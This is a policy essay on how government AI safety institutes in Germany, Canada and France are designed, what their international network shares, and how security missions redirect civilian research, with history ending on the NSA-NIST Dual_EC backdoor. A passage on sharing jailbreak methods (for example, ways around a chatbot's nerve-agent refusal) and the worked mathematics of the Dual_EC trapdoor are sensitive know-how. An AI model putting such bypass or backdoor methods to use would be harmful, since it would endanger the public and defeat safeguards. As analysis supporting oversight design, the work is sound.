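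Under the German design, a developer that volunteered a model for testing might also fear that the findings would reach enforcement staff at the Bundesnetzagentur. The Institute for Law & AI, which published the article by Pralle and colleagues, describes the new body's mandate as purely non-regulatory. But the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) has been Germany's market surveillance authority under the AI Act since 29 July, and it also takes complaints. Pralle and colleagues make a case for turning the new body into a limited company, partly for pay and flexibility. A separate company could also keep its files from both agencies if its statutes required that.

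At a meeting in Bonn on 17 July, the French and German governments agreed that their institutes would cooperate. They also plan to strengthen the AI Office's expertise and to promote their cooperation in the EU, the United Nations and NATO. Their declaration included no projects or budget. If the plan goes ahead, the AI Office, the supervisor that the law separates most clearly from defence work, could come to rely on experts from INESIA, which the SGDSN helps to lead, and Article 2(3) would not prevent this.

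### Canada: a civilian host with a security line in its programme

Canada announced its institute in November 2024 and housed it in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry ministry. The government gave it C$50 million over five years. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the AI minister, describes two separate streams of research.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) manages one research stream of Canada's AI safety institute under a funding agreement, and researchers choose the projects in it. Those projects include work on misinformation and on dialect bias in AI models. This arrangement has therefore left room for research on bias, which the British institute excludes.

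The government directs the other stream, which the National Research Council carries out. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) gave "cybersecurity and national security" as examples of the priorities this stream would serve. ISED's note mentions 13 projects in the stream, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents. None of the named subjects is plainly military. Still, if a security agency wanted a study, it would naturally fit in this stream, and the researchers in the first stream could carry on as before.

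Cyber defence has since become more prominent. On 3 December 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave the institute C$2 million for cyber defence research, days after an attack on government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). The sum equals a fifth of the institute's average yearly funding. It is for understanding AI-enabled attacks, securing AI agents and detecting threats earlier, all of which protect the public, but the subject was chosen before the institute received the money.

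Canada obtained Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026 through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). The centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the signals intelligence agency. CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Canada Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists foreign intelligence and active cyber operations among the agency's tasks. Canada's security agency therefore didn't need the civilian institute to obtain an unreleased model. A separate institute is easier to protect when security agencies have their own access to models, though it may also have less influence on the most important decisions.

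### The designs compared

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Formal security role | Publication practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act, for its powers | None over purely military or national security systems | Publishes on methods; practice on test results unknown |
| INESIA, France | Four public bodies | Unknown | SGDSN shares the lead; ANSSI is a member | Publishes on methods; practice on test results unknown |
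| German institute | BSI and Bundesnetzagentur, for now | National Security Council decision; permanent form unsettled | BSI handles cybersecurity | Unknown |
| Canadian institute | ISED | Unknown; agreements govern its research | National security is a priority of the government-directed stream | Recommends openness with exceptions; has published joint tests |

Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have institutes, and all three belong to the international network of these institutes. The network includes both INESIA and bodies with much looser security links, so membership doesn't show how close an institute's security links are. We have not established who hosts the three Asian institutes or what duties they have to security agencies. Singapore's public work has been on testing, including guidance on how to evaluate a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

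### What the international network can share

Ten governments and the institutes representing them launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026 and did not include Germany.

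In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name too. The group is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. "Measurement" accurately describes the members' joint work. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

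The members have mostly worked on subjects that need little secrecy. Singapore and Britain led tests of models in several languages, and Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Members published joint test results at the Paris summit in February 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul and finished their first guidance document, on topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping scores comparable and bringing out a model's full ability.

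The network's members haven't settled what to share. The AI Security Institute listed it as an open question in February 2026, and the Canadian institute proposed an answer in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The paper argues that evaluators should be as open as they can but give different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. If testers found a way around a chatbot's refusal to help with nerve agents, the developer and the network's members could receive the method over a secure channel. The public would learn that the weakness existed and roughly how the testers had looked for it. Sets of weapons questions would go only to vetted recipients who needed them for a legitimate purpose.

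That is a sensible plan for keeping dangerous details from criminals, but it does much less to prevent redirection. It names the network's members as examples of trustworthy recipients but has no rule about what a member may pass on to its own security agencies. INESIA could receive a jailbreak method to improve safety, and the SGDSN, which helps lead INESIA, might then gain access to it. The proposal asks evaluators to state the purpose of each test and any conflict of interest, and it would help to ask recipients for a matching statement.

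*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) makes only a tentative proposal, because the factors behind such decisions keep changing. One such change was the American halt on publication in June 2026. By July, a member might have been unable to release information that it would have been willing to share in May.

There is already another route for classified results. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed the partnership between their institutes and planned staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will share sensitive reporting through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes are the intelligence allies Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Four of them have institutes in the network, and the network's other six members are outside the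 alliance.

Members can therefore share some results even though one of them does classified work, but not equally with every member. Suppose the US institute learned in a classified test that a model supplied a missing step in making a weapon. It might tell Britain and Canada through intelligence channels. Kenya or Singapore would probably get a general warning at most, although their citizens could use the same model. The US institute also owes developers confidentiality, which further limits what it can share. Members can still share methods, since they can explain how they run a test without revealing what they found.

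### Does the design predict openness?

EU law separates the EU's AI supervisor from military systems. Canada separates civilian from security work mainly by choosing which body hosts its institute. Germany does the same for now, although a security council founded the German institute. France hardly separates the two in how it steers INESIA, though most of INESIA's member bodies are civilian.

These differences don't match what the institutes publish. The US institute has a civilian host but stopped publishing its assessments, while Britain's kept publishing under an interim director from GCHQ. Canada's institute has a civilian host and recommends openness, which fits the idea that an institute's design affects what it publishes, but France's INESIA has also published guidance, and security officials share control of it. The German institute is too new to count as evidence.

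A handful of cases couldn't prove much even if they did fit a pattern, because the institutes also differ in money, political backing and access to models. Access may be the biggest difficulty. The British and American institutes have tested unreleased models and found things that a government might want to hide. There is no public evidence that the Canadian or French institute has done the same, and it is easier for an institute to be open when it has few secrets. Their designs won't be properly tested until one of them has a damaging result about an important model and a security agency asks it to stay silent.

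## How does an agency's mission shape what its researchers study and publish?

Publication is the easiest part of research independence for outsiders to observe, because they notice when reports stop appearing. By that measure, the British institute is doing well and the American one badly. But a government can influence which questions are studied, which methods are used and who does the work, even if it lets the researchers publish everything they find.

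### Four decisions

A research institution is independent when it decides what to study, how to study it, who does the work and what to publish. An outside agency can take over one of these decisions without controlling the others.

An agency's mission affects what its researchers publish most widely through the choice of questions, because they can't publish findings on questions they never studied. In the DeepSeek evaluations, for example, the US institute's mission helped determine which models the public would learn about, but the researchers could still report honestly on those models.

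An agency's mission can shape how its researchers test a model, including the kind of attacker they assume, the data they use and how long they keep trying. A test for military planners might pair the model with a trained hacker, while a test for the public might pair it with a novice. Both results could be correct, but they would measure what different users can do with the model. Choosing to test with classified data can rule out publication months before the researchers have results. The NSA's role in NIST's encryption standards is an older example of a security agency influencing a civilian agency's technical work.

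Decisions about staff and leaders affect later research without any further instruction, because researchers mostly propose studies in fields they know. An institute that hires hackers will get proposals about hacking. If it also requires security clearances, it will usually be unable to hire foreign researchers. The White House's removal of Collin Burns directly affected a decision of this kind, regardless of its effect on the research.

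Publication decisions include whether to release a report, when to release it, and how much detail to include. A three-month delay can do as much damage as a ban if developers have replaced the model the report covers by then.

Interference with publication tends to leave evidence, because there is a finished report, a person who wrote it and an order to withhold it. News of the American order reached the press within days. If a study is never started, there is no report to leak. Suppose ten researchers at an institute study how chatbots affect teenagers. A minister makes cyber defence the priority, and over two years eight of the ten move to it. All their cyber defence papers are published in full, and nobody censors any work on teenagers, but the public knows less about how chatbots affect teenagers than it would have.

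The minister in this example may have been right, since elected governments are entitled to set priorities for bodies they pay for. But people can't weigh the loss if nobody has recorded it.

### Two tasks and one set of staff

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled a "principal" that delegates several tasks to an "agent", who decides how to divide its effort among them. A reward for one task makes the agent work harder but also draws its attention away from the others. One of their examples is a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

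For an AI safety institute, the government is the principal and the institute is the agent. A small version of the model, without the original's treatment of risk, needs only two tasks. Let *e*₁ be the amount of security work and *e*₂ the amount of public research. The cost to the institute is

*C* = ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + *g*·*e*₁·*e*₂.

The squared terms make each additional unit of a task cost more than the last. The number *g* measures how much the tasks compete for the same people and computers. If *g* is positive, more security work makes public research costlier, and if it is zero, security work has no effect on that cost.

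Each task brings a reward *w* per unit of effort. For a public body, this reward is rarely money paid to individuals. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009), a law article on agencies with several goals, lists the ways Congress and the president reward and punish agencies. They can raise or cut a budget, hold an unpleasant hearing, widen or narrow an agency's jurisdiction, or remove its political appointees.

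The institute increases each kind of work until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. This gives two equations, *w*₁ = *e*₁ + *g*·*e*₂ and *w*₂ = *e*₂ + *g*·*e*₁, with the solution

*e*₁ = (*w*₁ − *g*·*w*₂)/(1 − *g*²) and *e*₂ = (*w*₂ − *g*·*w*₁)/(1 − *g*²).

The reward for security work, *w*₁, has a minus sign in the formula for public research. The table gives the results for *g* = 0.5. Doubling capacity means halving the cost *C* of any given amount of work.

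| Situation | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Security work | Public research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Higher reward for security work | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Higher reward for security work, capacity doubled | 3 | 2 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| Equal rewards, capacity doubled | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

When the reward for security work rises from 2 to 3, public research halves, even though the reward for public research hasn't changed and nobody has cut its funding or told anyone to stop. Total effort rises from 2.67 to 3.33, so the institute looks busier. If the reward for security work reached 4, public research would stop.

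If capacity doubles at the same time, public research returns to 1.33. The count of public reports would not change, even though public research has fallen from half of the institute's work to a fifth. The growing number of British publications therefore can't show whether the institute has shifted towards security work.

A government could restore public research to 1.33 without enlarging the institute by raising the reward for it to 2.5, but it would need some way to tell good public research from bad. A security agency that asks for a briefing soon knows whether it got a useful answer. The benefit of public research is harder to see because it is spread among developers, other researchers and ordinary users, and may consist of an accident that never happened. Ministers can count papers, but rewarding the institute for each one would soon lead it to write shorter papers. Secret briefings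 are easier to judge only for the agency that ordered them, since a legislature that can't read them has no good way to judge them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if a task can't be measured, the government can encourage it only by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. Suppose security work can be measured perfectly and public research can't be measured, but researchers do some public research out of interest alone. The best reward for security work is then *B*₁ − *g*·*B*₂, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the public of one more unit of security work and of public research, and *g* is the amount of public research lost for each extra unit of security work. If both values are 2 and *g* is 0.5, the government should reward security work at 1, half of what it is worth. In the more extreme case where an essential task can't be measured and competes fully with one that can, the best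 contract is a fixed wage. The closest equivalent for an institute would be a secure yearly budget that didn't depend on pleasing any one agency.

### What the example leaves out

Many researchers would publish even if no minister cared. Suppose professional pride adds 0.5 to the value they place on each unit of public research, whatever the reward for security work. Public research then starts at 2 instead of 1.33 and falls to 1.33 instead of 0.67. The public is better off in both situations, but the fall is the same size. Researchers could prevent it only by doing something the formula doesn't allow for, such as refusing the extra security work or resigning.

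The tasks may also share skills and tools, so *g* could be negative. At *g* = −0.5 with equal rewards of 2, effort on each task is 4. When the reward for security work rises to 3, effort on public research rises to 4.67. The worry about redirection therefore depends on whether the two kinds of work compete or help each other.

At an AI safety institute, security work and public research probably both support each other and compete for staff time. The same simulated company network can be used for a public report and for advice to a cyber defence agency, but someone who spends a month on a classified test can't spend that month writing a public paper. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger at any of these institutes. A reasonable guess is that competition is weakest where both kinds of work need the same test and strongest for subjects that security agencies have no use for.

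The example also treats an institute as a single decision-maker, though its director may want the security work and its scientists may not. Much of the evidence for the theory comes from business. For example, electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the model, but a sales force is very different from a government laboratory.

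### Why agencies settle on one mission

Biber predicts that government agencies will do badly on hard-to-measure goals that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even if officials want exactly what Congress wants and no industry has captured the agency. If he is right, an institute could gradually do less public research without anyone acting in bad faith.

An agency could correct the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal, but Biber gives several reasons why it might not try. Government often pays less than industry, so an agency attracts staff by offering a clear mission, and those staff resist having it diluted. An agency also has reason to narrow vague goals because they make it hard for employees to show a later employer that they did good work. And an agency that has long hired from one profession tends to keep seeing its job as that profession does.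 AI safety institutes compete with rich companies for engineers, so they have good reason to offer a clear mission, although they are too young to have much history to overcome.

His main case is the US Forest Service, which Congress created around 1900 to protect watersheds and produce timber. Laws of 1960 and 1976 added wildlife, recreation and other goals. The service nonetheless increased its timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s, and in a 1990 survey its own employees described it as heavily focused on timber. In the 1970s wildlife biologists began to warn that logging of old forests threatened the spotted owl, but the service was slow to collect information about the bird, so it had little research to suppress.

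Biber concedes that congressional committees and President Reagan also pressed for more timber. The case therefore doesn't show very well whether the agency's habits or its orders were responsible, though the result was the same for anyone who wanted to know about the owl.

Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks. In one of his examples, which Biber retells, the FBI long preferred to pursue bank robberies and kidnappings over drug distribution and organised crime. Robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and drug work carried a greater risk of corruption.

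Wilson's examples also suggest that agencies may resist redirection. According to a review of the book by the policy consultant davekasten, the Social Security Administration was proud of sending pensions out on time and hated having to judge who was disabled. Morale collapsed and the agency missed its deadlines. The Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. Both agencies cared more about keeping to the work they knew than about growing. By the same reasoning, researchers who joined an institute to protect the public might be slow to carry out military commissions.

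In an earlier book on the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, Wilson went further, claiming that leaders cannot simply choose, revise or discard what an agency does (quoted in John DiIulio, *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, The Regulatory Review, 2012). The American institute's history partly supports this. Its testing reportedly continued through the changes of remit and leader, but its public reports stopped on an instruction from the White House. An agency's culture seems to protect questions and methods better than publication, which one person can stop by withholding approval. The culture also weakens as people leave, and a small institute can replace half its staff in a year or two.

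Wilson also distinguished the people in an agency by their jobs. Operators do the basic work, executives seek money, autonomy and political support, and managers stand between them. In The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), Donald Kettl uses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to show how a warning can fail to reach the top. The night before the launch, worried staff at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the rocket's seals fail. NASA managers, anxious about delays, rejected the warning, and the top executives never heard it, though no censor was involved. At an AI institute, a tester's doubts could likewise be lost before they reach a minister's briefing, especially if the minister is in a hurry.

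Having many goals harms some agencies more than others. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, a 2018 study of US federal agencies, found that those balancing more programmes performed worse. The harm seemed to come mainly when an agency had to support and restrain the same people. The American institute is in that position, since its 2025 remit is both to enhance American innovation and to test American models. A military task might create less conflict, because the armed forces would be the institute's customer and not the subject of its tests. The conflict would return if the institute had to judge whether a military system was safe.

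One remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and Biber discusses splitting an agency along similar lines. But according to the 2018 study, separating or ranking missions can lead agencies to neglect some goals and coordinate poorly. Lee (2019) similarly criticises putting an agency's "core mission" first, which he expects to encourage selective attention. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that one organisation can do better than two if its competing missions depend on coordinated work. This may apply to AI institutes, because the people who find out how a model attacks a network are often best able to warn the public about it.

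### Physics on military money

American physics after the Second World War is a large test of how funding from security agencies affects research. Forman (1987), in *Behind Quantum Electronics*, studied national security as the basis of physical research in the United States from 1940 to 1960. By his figures, which Kaiser (2020) presented to MIT students in *Cold War Classroom*, the military provided 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Physicists knew how dependent they were on this funding. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, wrote that a great part of the country's physical research over the previous fifteen years had been related to national security in some way.

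The laser is a clear gain from this period. The Defense Department funded the basic research behind it, according to *The Laser*, a leaflet from the AAU, an association of research universities. Charles Townes, who helped pioneer the maser, the laser's microwave predecessor, negotiated an Air Force contract for his work. In the same months, Physics Today reports, the Office of Naval Research asked him to organise a conference with "Quantum Electronics" in its title. By 1964 the Air Force had counted more than 500 research groups studying the laser. Hospitals and electronics companies later found non-military uses for it.

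The funding shares show how much power the military had over the choice of research questions, but not how it used that power. *Cold war and hot physics* describes physics as flourishing under defence-related patronage, including particle physics as well as the branches of electronics directly useful to security. This is roughly what the multitask model predicts when capacity grows quickly and the tasks share skills. Some questions may still have been neglected, but research that was never done is harder for historians to count than published papers.

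### What the Navy wanted to know about the ocean

Oceanography shows the gap more clearly, because the Navy had fairly specific needs. During the Cold War it wanted to know the shape of the sea floor and the properties of the water its submarines travelled through. In her 2021 book *Science on a Mission*, the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that the Navy's money was "both enabling and constricting", producing important knowledge but also lasting areas of ignorance. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in a review of the book, say that she traces the Navy's effect on both the priorities and the practices of American oceanography.

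Naval funding helped to revolutionise the study of deep ocean circulation and plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. Plate tectonics is the most famous subject to have benefited. Research on sea life benefited less. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed to study giant squid with Alvin, a submersible that the Navy funded and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution operated. Animals were not among the Navy's main concerns, and Science News suggests that scientists could otherwise have glimpsed the squid much sooner.

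The contrast fits the model well, although one proposal is weak evidence and Aldrich might have searched for years without finding a squid. Geologists and submarine commanders both wanted to know about the sea floor, so naval and scientific work helped each other. A dive to look for squid would have used time on the same vessel and given the Navy little in return. At an AI institute, research on whether people can control an AI model might be like the sea-floor work, because armies also need it, while a study of how chatbots affect lonely people might be like the squid search.

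Briscoe, who reviewed the book for the journal Oceanography, thinks Oreskes is making a stronger claim, that a funder's motives probably taint the research so that readers can't fully trust it. Oreskes warns in her introduction that scientists overestimate their ability to keep their integrity, and she mentions tobacco and pharmaceutical research. But neglecting squid wouldn't make a measurement of deep currents wrong. The comparison with tobacco also needs care, because a tobacco company wants a particular answer about cancer, whereas a navy with submarines at sea usually wants the true depth of the water.

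An intelligence service that wants to know whether an AI model can break into a network has good reason to want an accurate test. A ministry that has already bought the model, or a commerce department that promotes it, may prefer a favourable result. Military funding is therefore more likely to bias which questions researchers study than what they find, unless the agency has money or reputation at stake in the result.

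### Would the research have existed anyway?

Defenders of the Navy could reply to Oreskes that without its money, American oceanography, whatever its gaps, might never have grown large, and there might have been no Alvin for Aldrich to ask for. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the partnership between the oceanographers and the Navy fruitful, while also describing her concern about who pays for research.

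President Eisenhower's 1953 cut to military research spending gives this reply some support. Universities scaled down their programmes in response, according to a history from Optica, the optics society. Boston University closed an optics laboratory it had inherited from Harvard, so the scientists there could not use the same equipment to study whatever they liked. Some of them became the core of Itek, a company founded in 1957 with money from the Rockefeller family. The episode is weaker evidence of what would have happened if a civilian agency had offered comparable funds.

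The reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks that neglected questions would have prospered without military money, but a weaker one to someone who wants civilian money instead. In the example with two tasks, public research stood at 1.33 before the expansion. It stayed at 1.33 when a security agency doubled capacity and raised the reward for its own work, so the agency could truthfully claim to have taken nothing away. A civilian funder that doubled capacity and kept the rewards equal would have raised public research to 2.67.

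Whether the higher figure is the right comparison depends on politics. In the early Cold War, Congress might not have paid for a comparable fleet of research ships to study squid. An AI institute's director faces the same uncertainty when a defence ministry offers money. If the ministry's offer is the only way to hire ten more evaluators, and the existing researchers keep their time and their projects, accepting it may not deprive the public of any research. If the finance ministry would have paid for the same ten people, or if the director has to lend the ministry her best staff, the public loses research it would otherwise have had.

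## What happened when earlier civilian agencies worked with security agencies?

NIST, the civilian agency that houses the US institute, has worked with the NSA on computer security for decades. In 1987 Congress gave NIST's predecessor the job of setting security rules for civilian computers because it didn't want the NSA to do it. But NIST kept relying on the NSA's expertise, and in 2006 it published a standard that very probably gave the NSA a secret way to break the encryption of anyone who used it.

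Governments can try to remedy a conflict of this kind by separating the two functions or by housing them together. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 but decided after 2013 not to split the NSA. Britain put a public cyber defence body inside GCHQ in 2016.

### The NSA's authority over civilian computers

In September 1984 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on the security of telecommunications and computers. Foreign states, terrorists and criminals could intercept government data, and a collection of unclassified records could reveal a secret that no single record contained. In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed 25 computer systems in civilian agencies and found all 25 vulnerable. In its testimony that June, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*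 (1985), GAO called the directive a positive step.

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) made the director of the NSA "national manager" for telecommunications and information systems security, under the defense secretary. The director could "review and approve all standards" for computer security. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, could still issue such standards, but only if a steering group of senior officials approved them. The directive covered both classified information and sensitive unclassified information whose loss could harm national security.

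The NSA seems to have wanted this arrangement. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, quotes a memo by Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director. Brooks wrote that the NSA had "engineered" the directive and that the directive removed the Bureau from the work.

Civilian agencies had seats on the committee that would write the detailed policies, but defence and intelligence bodies held 12 of its 22 votes. In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy that extended "sensitive" information to economic, financial, agricultural and many other kinds of data. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, told Congress that the definition covered all data that anyone would spend money on. Companies that sold access to databases feared that the NSA would restrict what they could offer. Poindexter's successor withdrew the policy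 in March 1987 after negotiations with Congress.

### Congress chooses the civilian agency

Congress then moved the work back by law. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology explained why in its report on the bill, *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). The committee agreed that the government needed one body in charge of computer security, but it thought NSDD-145 could give the national security community too great a role in civilian agencies. It also worried about secrecy. Representative Jack Brooks told the committee that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything."

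The NSA's director, William Odom, objected that the bill would make the Bureau duplicate work that his agency already did well. Kammer conceded that the NSA had technical skills the Bureau was unlikely ever to acquire. The NSA also opposed the bill less openly. An internal CIA memo, *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, described the NSA's strategy as delaying the bill in the hope that Congress would run out of time.

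Kammer also testified that the two agencies had worked well together so far. Congress was therefore responding mostly to a risk of harm, though it had heard one complaint of actual harm. The NSA had announced that it would stop certifying the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the Bureau's method for scrambling data, after 1988. A BankAmerica manager said the announcement had slowed the spread of encryption in banking.

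The U.S. *Computer Security Act of 1987* became law on 8 January 1988. It made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for standards that protect sensitive unclassified information in federal computers, and left classified and military systems to others. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged that they suited civilian needs. The president could overrule a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify two committees of Congress and publish the decision. A later White House directive, NSD-42, again named a national manager and was framed around national security systems.

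This law is the best precedent for giving the US institute its own legal basis. It shows that Congress can take civilian work back from a security agency over that agency's objections. It also contained a safeguard that the institute lacked in June 2026, when White House officials stopped the institute's public reports without having to publish an order or notify anyone.

### The memorandum of 1989

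The law gave the final decision to NIST, the civilian agency, but NIST still lacked the NSA's mathematicians. In 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum on working together, which set up a group with three members from each side to review security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies couldn't agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could then go to the president. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was settled.

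Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that this procedure appeared to give the NSA more than the advisory role the law intended. A dispute could reach the president before NIST had proposed a standard, so the requirement to notify Congress might never apply. NIST replied that the procedure covered only plans for new research. Socolar answered that the NSA could then delay projects that NIST thought worthwhile. Delay at that stage is hard for outsiders to detect because they don't know which standards are planned.

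Brooks argued that the NSA should have an early say because once NIST proposed a new encryption method, the method would already be public and any objection would come too late. A security agency could make the same argument about a report on how to get past an AI model's safeguards. This is a good reason to let the agency comment early, but not to let its objection stop the work.

Some companies came to distrust NIST's relationship with the NSA. Nextgov's *House panel bolsters NIST security role* (1997) quotes Jim Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security, who said that this closeness had made NIST's relations with industry "adversarial". He complained about two standards that the NSA had designed, one for digital signatures and one for encryption with a spare key that the government could obtain. Bidzos was not neutral, since his company sold competing technology. But distrust among companies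 mattered because NIST needed them to adopt its standards voluntarily, much as the US institute needs developers to supply their models.

The agencies replaced the memorandum in 2010. The new version kept the review before publication, but the clause on review no longer included the appeals procedure. As NIST explained in 2014, a 2002 law directs it to consult other agencies, including the NSA, on its standards. The law doesn't require NIST to follow their advice.

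### How one number could unlock a generator

Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating numbers that look random, which computers use to make secret encryption keys. An eavesdropper who can predict these numbers can work out the keys and read the messages without breaking the encryption itself.

The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer can do this quickly, but on a large, well-chosen curve, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the number from the starting point and the result.

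The generator has two public points, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*, its internal state. In each round it performs two calculations, where x(·) means the first coordinate of a point:

output: *r* = x(*sQ*)

next state: *s*′ = x(*sP*)

The user receives most of *r* and never sees *s*. Suppose an attacker knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The attacker takes the output, reconstructs the point *sQ* and multiplies it by *d*:

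*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next state, and anyone who has the state can calculate every later output. For example, if *s* is 7 and *d* is 5, the attacker sees 7*Q* and multiplies it by 5 to get 35*Q*. Because *P* is 5*Q*, 35*Q* is the same as 7*P*, so the attacker gets the next state without learning that *s* was 7.

The smallest version of the generator drops only 16 of the 256 bits in each output. The attacker therefore has to try up to 65,536 possibilities and check which one predicts the next output correctly, which a computer can do easily. If the generator dropped half of the bits, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try.

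Whoever chooses the points can easily know *d* by picking *Q* and *d* first and calculating *P* from them. Someone who sees only *P* and *Q* would have to work backwards to find *d*. A suitable *d* exists for any two such points on the curves in the standard, so its existence isn't suspicious in itself, but it matters whether anyone knows it.

### The warnings that NIST set aside

The Dual_EC generator entered the NIST standard through X9, an industry committee that was writing its own standard. NIST and the NSA both took part, and the NSA contributed the generator and supplied *P* and *Q*. NIST then based its standard on the committee's work.

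The fullest account of what followed is the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's outside review, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). In a separate assessment included in the review, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten says that researchers discovered in 2005 that whoever chose the points could predict the output, and that NIST learned of this through the committee the same year.

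In 2006 researchers also showed that the generator's output was slightly biased, with some values more likely than others. In Felten's view, that alone should have disqualified it. NIST could have corrected the bias by discarding more of each output, but the NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST accepted its word. It later emerged that the correction would also have made the backdoor impractical to use.

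NIST published the standard in 2006 with four generators, including Dual_EC. It had responded to the warning about the points by adding instructions for users to generate their own, but the instructions didn't explain why anyone might want to. NIST still recommended the NSA's points, and a product had to include them to pass its validation programme.

Two researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, drew wider attention to the problem in 2007, and the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed it in Wired. NIST told Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone knew the "secret numbers" and had no plans to withdraw the method. Its staff later told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to include a method that could have one.

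NIST's reasons were ordinary. The Defense Department was already using the generator in its original form, and NIST thought a trapdoor was unlikely. Its staff had little time and focused on the generators they understood best. None was an expert on elliptic curves, while the NSA had many such experts. NIST also adopted too much from the industry committee, whose members were used to compromise and would often accept a seemingly harmless proposal if one determined member wanted it.

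NIST had validated more than 50 products or components that included Dual_EC, though many may never have used it. Some versions of BSAFE, a widely sold encryption library from RSA, used Dual_EC by default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. RSA denied entering into any contract with the intention of weakening its products.

### What is proven about Dual_EC

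In September 2013, according to Access Now's *It's not you, it's me*, the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to "influence policies, standards, and specification" for commercial encryption and to put weaknesses into commercial systems. The NSA would be able to exploit these systems while their owners still believed them secure.

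These documents, the mathematics and NIST's own account establish that the NSA proposed Dual_EC, supplied the points and argued against a correction that would have prevented a trapdoor. They also show that the NSA had a programme aimed at creating this kind of weakness, and that NIST knew a trapdoor was possible but kept the method anyway.

The evidence strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the NSA knew *d*. Felten considered it "highly likely" that the agency had created a trapdoor. Vint Cerf, a Google executive on the same panel, wrote more cautiously of the "potential" for one. Nobody has published the number, and the NSA hasn't explained how it chose the points. No public evidence shows that the agency used a trapdoor to read particular messages. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reflects some of this uncertainty by attributing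 the backdoor to media reports.

Felten found nothing to suggest that NIST was complicit, and as far as he could tell, its staff sincerely believed that there was no trapdoor. For a civilian agency, this is in some ways more worrying than complicity, because it means that honest staff weren't enough to protect the standard.

The design was dangerous even to people who trusted the NSA. Felten pointed out that a company, or a dishonest employee, could substitute another pair of points and gain the same power. Something like this seems to have happened at Juniper, a network equipment maker. In 2015 the company disclosed that its firewalls had contained unauthorised code for years, and outside researchers found that someone had replaced the *Q* in its version of Dual_EC. Who made the change has never been publicly established.

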